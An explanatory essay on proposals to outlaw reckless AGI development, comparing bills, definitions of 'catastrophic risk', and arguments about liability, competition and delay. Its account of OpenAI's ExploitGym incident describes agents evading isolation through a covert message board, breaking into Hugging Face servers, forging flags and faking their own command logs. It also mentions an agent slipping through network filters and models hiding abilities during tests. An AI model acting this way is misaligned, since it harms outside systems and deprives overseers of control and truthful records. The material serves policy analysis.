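# Prohibiting reckless AGI development: the arguments and the ways to define "reckless"

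## What a ban on reckless AGI development would forbid

A ban on reckless AGI development would make it unlawful to build, use or release a very capable AI system in a way that carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Campaigners, researchers and some lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom want such a law, but they disagree about what it should prohibit. California's legislature passed one version in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed another in 2025, then dropped the relevant clause in negotiations with the state's governor. No government has enacted an outright ban on the more powerful systems that many of the proposals target.

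Anyone drafting such a law must decide early which part of a developer's work to forbid, and to do that they need to know roughly how the work is done.

### From training run to release

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such a model consists largely of weights, a vast set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run a huge amount of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, while software adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's predictions. They then train the model further, using methods that include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

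The developer also tests the model and may deploy it internally, letting its own staff use it for tasks such as writing code or helping with AI research before anyone outside the company can. Release usually means selling access over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Some developers publish the weights instead, and after that nobody can reliably recall the copies.

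When a model becomes dangerous depends on the kind of harm. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is most dangerous once the public can use it. A model that could escape its developer's control might do so from inside the company's network, without ever being released. A ban on release deals with the first problem but may do nothing about the second.

California's SB 53, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how much a law's scope can depend on its definition of "deploy". The law requires disclosure and does not ban any model. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the third party receives it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. This definition excludes internal use, so the legislature had to write separate duties for it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million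 must describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a narrower prohibition. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme. "Deploy" means giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept its model in-house would not breach the prohibition. It would still have to join the programme and hand over material on request, and that duty would also apply to developers who had only taken steps to start a training run. The penalty for breaking either rule would be at least $1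 million a day.

The California Legislature's vetoed *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed them to use it only for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate, would intervene before any particular model exists, by stopping construction of the large data centres on which developers train and run models.

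### AGI, superintelligence and catastrophic risk

Writers use "AGI" loosely. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, described it in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". Matching the best people is much harder than matching ordinary ones. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A law that banned "AGI" without defining it might now apply to a product already on sale, or it might not apply to anything that exists yet.

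Superintelligence usually means a system that goes far beyond people. The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Lawmakers have chosen other wordings, and these cover quite different sets of systems:

- Under Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, artificial superintelligence must show three traits together, or be easy to modify so that it does. It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed people across most domains, and it can potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control. The bill does not ban such a system. It uses the definition to tell officials what to look out for and report to Congress.
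- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), set a lower bar: matching or exceeding human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" is enough. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts.
- The bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament in September 2026 has no comparison with human intelligence in its central test. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a law firm's summary, it covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities.

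Suppose a developer builds a system that equals a competent professional at most desk work, surpasses nobody, and cannot modify itself. Most people would call that AGI. It would not be superintelligence as the Future of Life Institute defines it, and it would lack the third trait that Hawley and Blumenthal require. On the wording of their summary, Sanders and Casar would ban it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) leaves out such systems when it describes the target as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". The wording in the sponsors' summary is "match or exceed", which also covers systems that only match human cognition.

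"Catastrophic risk" has a more settled meaning, at least in American state law. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

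The figure of 50 is a drafting choice. An earlier version of the bill used 100, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, and New York's legislature also started from 100 deaths or serious injuries. All of these numbers are far below human extinction, the outcome that most alarms the campaigners. A statute built on California's definition puts a risk to 51 people and a risk to everyone in the same legal category, so any difference in how strictly the law handles them has to come from other provisions.

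Drafters also disagree about whether a near miss should count as a reportable incident. California's list of reportable "critical safety incidents" includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. *The FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would make loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt.

### Four kinds of proposal

News reports tend to use "ban" or "pause" for four different ideas, which would affect a developer in very different ways.

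The Future of Life Institute first proposed a temporary pause. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause would apply only to training, so products already on the market could stay there. The institute suggested judging which models were too powerful by the amount of computation used to train them.

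More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought it was too weak and wanted an indefinite pause. The pause never happened. Companies kept investing in larger training runs, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. The idea survived, but later proposals tie the end of a pause to an event instead of a date. For example, the data-centre moratorium in Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, among other conditions, and expressly lifted it. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too.

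A duty not to act recklessly, by contrast, has no end date and lets a developer go ahead with a model of any capability, so long as the risk stays within what the law will tolerate. SB 1047 included such a duty, barring the use or release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. So did New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to the National Law Review, that version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of causing very large damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this prohibition among the main differences between the New York bill and California's SB 53, which has no similar provision. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Responsible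 AI Safety and Education Act*, the prohibition was removed during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act in December 2025. Both states' laws now mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

A third approach is to prohibit a type of system until someone has shown it to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The second condition is unusual because it means that technical proof of safety would not be enough. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met, which a statute would need to do.

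The signatories were a broader group than in 2023. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and political figures of left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The number of signatures is unclear, since the statement's own site shows 71,390 and the institute's page of open letters gives 134,015. In polling commissioned by the institute, 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo, as thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. No government has adopted the prohibition, though Sanders's data-centre bill quotes both the statement and the 2023 letter as grounds for acting.

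The permanent ban is the most recent of the four ideas to reach a legislature. In September 2026 Sobel introduced his bill in London, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled theirs in Washington. Neither is likely to pass soon. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual British MPs very rarely become law, and that the American bill conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. The American bill also combines two of the four ideas. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026).

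A permanent ban would stop a company from building a superintelligent system even if it had strong evidence that the system would be safe. The 2025 Statement would let the company proceed once scientists broadly agreed and the public did too. A duty not to act recklessly would let it proceed without public agreement. A six-month pause would let both this company and a competitor with no evidence of safety proceed after six months.

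### The tests on offer

In law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That tells a developer rather little about whether next month's training run is legal. Proposals to make the idea usable rely on one or more of these tests:

- Legal standards of fault leave the question to a court, which looks at what the developer knew about the risk, what it did about it, and whether it had good reason to go ahead.
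- A risk threshold sets a maximum acceptable probability of a stated harm over a stated period, and development that exceeds it is unlawful.
- Capability limits rule out systems that have certain abilities, such as deceiving people or helping to design biological weapons.
- Limits on computing power restrict training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, on the theory that more computation generally produces a more capable model.
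- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, with which the developer must show that a system is acceptably safe before going further.
- Official testing gives a government body, or an auditor it approves, the job of examining the model, and in stronger versions the power to stop it.

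## The case for making reckless development illegal

For now, the company building a frontier model mostly decides for itself whether to start, continue or stop. Supporters of prohibiting reckless development argue that the company is also the party that gains most from going ahead, and that neither lawsuits nor voluntary promises make up for this conflict of interest.

### Risk without consent

Announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted the senator as saying that "people throughout the world must determine that future". The moral argument behind this can be set out in steps:

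1. Developing a frontier model exposes people outside the company to some risk of death or serious harm.
2. Those people have not agreed to the risk, and they cannot escape it by declining to use the product.
3. The company's owners take most of the profit, while outsiders bear most of the possible loss.
4. Nobody may impose a serious risk on others for private gain unless those people, or a public body acting for them, have accepted it.
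5. So the law should forbid developers to impose such a risk until a public body has accepted it.

People disagree about how large the risk is. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers that put the chance of losing control of future AI, leading to human extinction or a similar outcome, at 19%. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. But the argument would still work at 1% or much less, because few people would let a stranger take even a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing them for the stranger's profit.

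The claim about who gains is weaker. Outsiders receive little of a developer's profit, but they may benefit greatly from its products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. A patient saved by such a treatment has gained from a risk they never agreed to.

Critics can also point out that people impose risks on strangers all the time. Airlines and chemical plants do not ask permission from everyone they might kill, and a law requiring individual consent would shut them down. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that governments certify aircraft and license plants, so a public body has decided how much risk is acceptable. But this comparison supports only a publicly chosen limit on risk, not a demand for zero risk. It also leaves a gap, because Congress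 can accept a risk for Americans but not for everyone else an American model might harm.

### Why damages do not deter the largest harms

Courts can already make a company pay for harm it causes, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. But if the damages exceed its assets, it goes bankrupt, its shareholders generally lose only what they invested, and the victims bear the rest. So if a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth, the threat of damages makes the developer take account of only part of the harm.

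Suppose a developer worth $500 billion plans a training run with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payout is at most $5 billion. Safeguards costing $20 billion that cut the chance of disaster to 0.1% would reduce the expected harm by $90 billion, which makes them well worth buying for society. But they would reduce the developer's expected payout by only $4.5 billion, so a developer that thought only about lawsuits would not buy them.

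In the worst case, damages deter nothing, because no one would survive to claim them. Salib and Goldstein make this point about contracts. If humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other and one side broke the promise, there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue".

The argument applies only to harms that cost more than the company is worth. A $500 billion company could probably pay many times over for the smallest incident that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Lawsuits might deter incidents of that size well enough, especially under strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not at fault.

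A critic might therefore prefer fixing liability law to adding a prohibition. A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, so that they paid for the risk in advance. That would help, but insurers can also run out of money, and they have no past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. A critic might also reply that executives already have the strongest possible motive to be careful, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. But that motive works only on executives who believe in the danger, and one who puts the chance at one in a million will go ahead regardless.

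A fine that is due after the catastrophe has the same problem as damages. If the argument is right, the law needs to penalise the reckless act while the company can still pay, or use penalties other than money. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists two non-monetary penalties for the proposed ban, up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

### Harm that cannot be undone

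Older dangerous industries learned much of what they know about safety from their own accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can count on doing the same. They were writing about how companies manage risk, but their reasoning also supports a legal rule. Learning from accidents works only if people survive them and can correct the mistake. Some AI harms could be global and permanent, such as a pandemic from an AI-enabled biological weapon or the loss of control over autonomous systems. AI abilities can also improve quickly and unpredictably, so a dangerous one may emerge before safeguards are ready. A rule meant to prevent such harms therefore has to apply before anyone is hurt.

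Stelling and colleagues add that a capable system might hide its dangerous abilities during tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. This makes waiting for warning signs riskier. It also makes a rule adopted in advance harder to enforce, since officials would probably depend on the same tests.

Delay can do permanent harm too, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives. The argument could also justify banning almost any new technology, because someone can imagine it causing an irreversible disaster, and the law cannot forbid all new technologies. Supporters therefore need evidence that current AI development could plausibly lead to a loss of control. Much of their case rests on what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

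### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using computer tools. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

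The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages, writing messages by creating folders.

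METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to forge the flags, but they wrongly believed the scoring software would check how each flag was obtained. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents faked part of the record of their own commands, always on a small scale.

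The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after detecting it, let outsiders investigate and tightened its security. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in a shorter account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A critic of the ban can fairly call this an ordinary industrial accident from which the company learned without a prohibition.

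The dates make that reading harder to accept. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents got out again through a different flaw. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It says the leaders of its incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

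The damage stayed small largely because of the agents' goal, not because anyone stopped them. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. That is a personal forecast, and OpenAI has since had smaller incidents that also serve as warnings. The inquiry also had limits. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact non-public information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they said these agents were often unreliable.

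A ban on unsafe release would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If anything here was reckless, it was the decision to let the run continue in June or to resume testing in July. A court could judge either decision without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Why a careful company may lose out

Developers could act early without any law, but according to the argument from competition, they may not. A company that slows down alone bears the full cost of the delay and can lose customers and staff to a rival that keeps going. Each company therefore does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both were careful. If the companies do face these incentives, they will keep rushing until something changes the incentives.

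Here is an invented example with two companies, A and B. The figures are profits in billions of dollars.

| Choices | No penalty | $6 billion penalty for rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| A careful, B rushes | A 2, B 14 | A 2, B 8 |
| A rushes, B careful | A 14, B 2 | A 8, B 2 |
| Both rush | A 5, B 5 | A −1, B −1 |

Without a penalty, A earns more by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 14 by rushing and 10 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 5 by rushing and 2 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 5 each, half of what they would have earned by both being careful. With the penalty, A earns more by being careful, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 10 by being careful and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 2 by being careful and loses 1 by rushing.

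Any expected penalty above $4 billion would have this effect, since that is the most a company can gain by developing AGI hastily instead of carefully. If the authorities caught only a quarter of offenders, the fine would have to exceed $16 billion. By contrast, SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. At the minimum rate in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, $1 million a day, a company would have to break the law for about eleven years to owe $4 billion.

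The result depends on the order of the payoffs, which a critic can dispute. Suppose rushing alone earned only $9 billion because accidents drove customers away. Then a company that trusted its rival to be careful would be careful too, and the two would need reassurance about each other's plans more than punishment. A national penalty would also not restrain companies abroad.

People inside the industry describe the pressure as real. In a July 2026 statement, senior staff from several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the need for powerful defensive AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competition has also shaped written safety policies.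 Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let each company judge its safeguards against those of its competitors. Under Anthropic's policy, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

### Promises to stop, and what companies did

Several developers have promised to stop if their safeguards fall behind. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected these three promises and concluded that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a pause about two weeks earlier, but the written policies do leave companies a lot of discretion.

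Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of halting development when it could not meet its own safeguards. Four companies scored 50% on it, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

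| Company | Commitment in December 2025 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at "critical" levels of capability | Nothing on withdrawing models already in use |
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models | Softer wording on release decisions |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | "May temporarily" shut a system down | Optional, and only for "material and unjustifiable" risks |

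The scores rest partly on the scorers' judgement, and they measure companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, an outsider could not have predicted from these policies when any of the companies would stop. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

California now gives the policies some legal force. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking its own policy. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

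OpenAI's promise to halt faced a harder test that summer, when the company determined on 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Astra work that met new security requirements continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those safeguards were adequate, which the company judged for itself.

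OpenAI paused training again later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and done further tests. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt may have lasted only about six days, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on or just after Friday 25 September.

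A leading developer can therefore stop its most advanced work and start again. OpenAI wrote in August that doing so had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Critics of a ban can reasonably cite both pauses as evidence that companies respond to danger without a law. But each pause followed a failure, OpenAI decided when it had done enough, and its rivals did not have to join in. During the August slowdown, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Even a company that can absorb a two-week delay might not be able to absorb a year-long one.

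### Slowing down by agreement

If companies would lose too much by slowing down alone, they could agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging them to do so. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani reports that they allege the leaders illegally agreed to slow progress, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions.

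The suit's claims are unproven, and a court may find that public statements of support did not amount to an agreement. But the suit shows that coordinating carries a legal risk. Amodei had foreseen this risk and asked the US government in his essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

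On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability. It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal. According to the summary, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should fall or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

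The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A statute that bound every developer would therefore avoid the problem they complain of, though President Trump has rejected calls for one. An exemption would do less, because it would let companies A and B agree to be careful, but either could still raise its profit from $10 billion to $14 billion by breaking the agreement, unless someone could penalise the breach.

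## The case against a ban, and the replies

On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, published a statement opposing it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families, and that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". It wanted safety research to continue alongside development. Castro also predicted that China would keep developing AI despite a ban, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models conditions in which rival states would each pause out of self-interest.

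Castro opposed "a sweeping ban on future advances" and urged Congress to strengthen federal work on safety and testing. Someone could hold both views and still support a law against reckless development. The objections about harm from delay, lost safety research and the build-up of computing power apply mainly to stopping development altogether. Doubts about the probability of catastrophe and fears about who would gain power also apply to narrower laws.

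### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, each year of delay would mean roughly 60 million preventable deaths. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, models this argument mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will die of the disease.

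The basic model has four main assumptions:

- Only the interests of people alive today count.
- Without superintelligence, these people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, they have 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies at the moment of launch. Safety research reduces the chance of this by a constant proportion each year.
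- Somebody can choose the launch date, and the choice has no side effects.

Suppose first that the only options are to launch now or never. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any x below 97.1%, so even a 90% risk of extinction would be worth taking.

Now suppose that people can wait. Take a launch that would carry a 50% risk today, and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the launch comes after t years, the average person alive today can expect this many more years of life:

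40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9^t)

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second part is 1,400 years, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and by the chance that the launch goes well. The table gives the results for several dates. Its last column assumes instead that success raises life expectancy from 40 years to only 60.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | People from today still alive | Expected years if success brings 1,400 | Expected years if success brings 60 |
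|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 | 30 |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 | 47 |
| In 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 | 50 |
| In 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 429 | 46 |
| Never | None | None | 40 | 40 |

The best launch date is 9.4 years away, matching the figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Waiting is worthwhile at first because a year of research cuts the risk that the launch kills everyone by five percentage points, while ordinary causes kill only about 2.5% of people in that year. After about nine years, another year would cut the risk by only about two points, and the deaths from waiting would cancel out the gain. The risk at launch would still be 19%.

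This answer depends on several assumptions. If success brings only 20 extra years, the best launch date moves to about 19.5 years from now, and launching today is worse than never launching. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, enjoy life more after the launch, or value each extra year less than the one before. In this example, the best wait under those versions ranges from 6.7 to 11.3 years.

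The assumption that most favours an early launch is that only people alive today count, so their ordinary deaths during the wait weigh against delay. Suppose instead that the goal is for humanity to survive, whoever its members are, and that some other disaster has a 0.1% chance each year of wiping everyone out. The best wait is then about 38 years, and the risk at launch is below 1%. The difference is even greater if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. Counting only people alive today, it is then best to launch at once and accept a 50% risk, because research lowers the risk so little within a lifetime. If the goal is humanity's survival, it is best to wait about 170 years.

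Bostrom acknowledges this. He sets future generations aside for later work and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer is too convenient and fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without "consent from a solid majority of the world's population".

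A worldwide vote would not remove the conflict of interests. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy majority could vote for a delay that dying people would never have accepted. Supporters of a ban should admit that this is a real drawback.

Supporters of a ban can also reply that the benefits would arrive more slowly than in the model, where death rates fall at the moment of launch. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A ban on superintelligence would also leave weaker AI free to help with medical research. If weaker AI found a way to slow ageing, waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom accepts this point and says that a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline, for example, might justify waiting 50 years.

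Delay does the most harm under a permanent ban, which gives up the benefits of AGI for good. A ban on reckless conduct delays only projects that are too dangerous, and only until they become safer. In the example, both Bostrom's model and a recklessness law would require the developer to wait. The law would probably require a longer wait, since few legislatures would tolerate a 19% chance of killing everyone.

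### Safety research that needs frontier models

A ban on building systems that are ready to become AGI would prevent the "safety windfall" that Bostrom expects from them. Researchers can learn only so much about a future system by studying weaker ones, but once they had such a system, they could test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. So he favours building such a system quickly, then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

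The windfall is an assumption, and so are many of the estimates on the other side. Nobody has measured how much a year's pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, supposes that a 12-month pause would reduce it to 40%, and uses this judgement to set how productive safety research is. When the judgement is varied, the estimated risk under one method of funding safety work ranges from 43% to 58%.

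Supporters of a ban can answer that researchers still have plenty to study in existing models. OpenAI's staff failed to understand what their own agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face, and they would not have needed a more powerful model to investigate those agents' behavior. A pause in training would leave existing models available, along with the chips to run experiments on them.

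Another danger in Bostrom's plan is that a system able to escape its developer's control might do so while the developer is still studying it. In his model the catastrophe happens at launch, so developers can safely study a finished system for as long as they keep it from the public. He does consider that the world might become more dangerous once such systems exist, and finds that this favours shorter pauses. But if the risk of escape during research is high, the chance to study a finished system is not a good enough reason to rush to build one.

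A ban on reckless conduct can still allow research, as SB 1047 would have. Bostrom thinks a law that allows development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria. His own model of safety testing illustrates the difficulty, because its tests can pick out a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

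### More abrupt progress after a pause

If a law stops developers from training larger models, chipmakers can still make better chips and researchers can find more efficient methods. When the law ends, developers could use several years of improvements at once. Writers on AI call this build-up an overhang. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump in capabilities could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

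For example, suppose the computing power available to a developer doubles every year. Without a pause, the developer trains a model with twice today's computing power next year and one with four times as much the year after. With a two-year pause, it skips the first model and trains only the second. It may have learned more about safety by then, but it won't have observed the first model in use.

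*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the danger of making AI more capable separately from the danger of living with AI at its current level. A pause stops the first danger, but the second continues. Extending the pause by a month is worthwhile if what researchers learn in that month reduces later danger by more than the month adds. This rule assumes that, after the pause, the developer goes through the same stages at the same pace as it would have without one. If computing power has grown in the meantime, the developer may move faster, and the rule would no longer hold.

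A legislature could deal with part of the problem by limiting how much larger each new training run may be after the pause. It could also slow the growth of computing power, as the data-centre moratorium in Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would. Neither measure would stop researchers from finding better methods.

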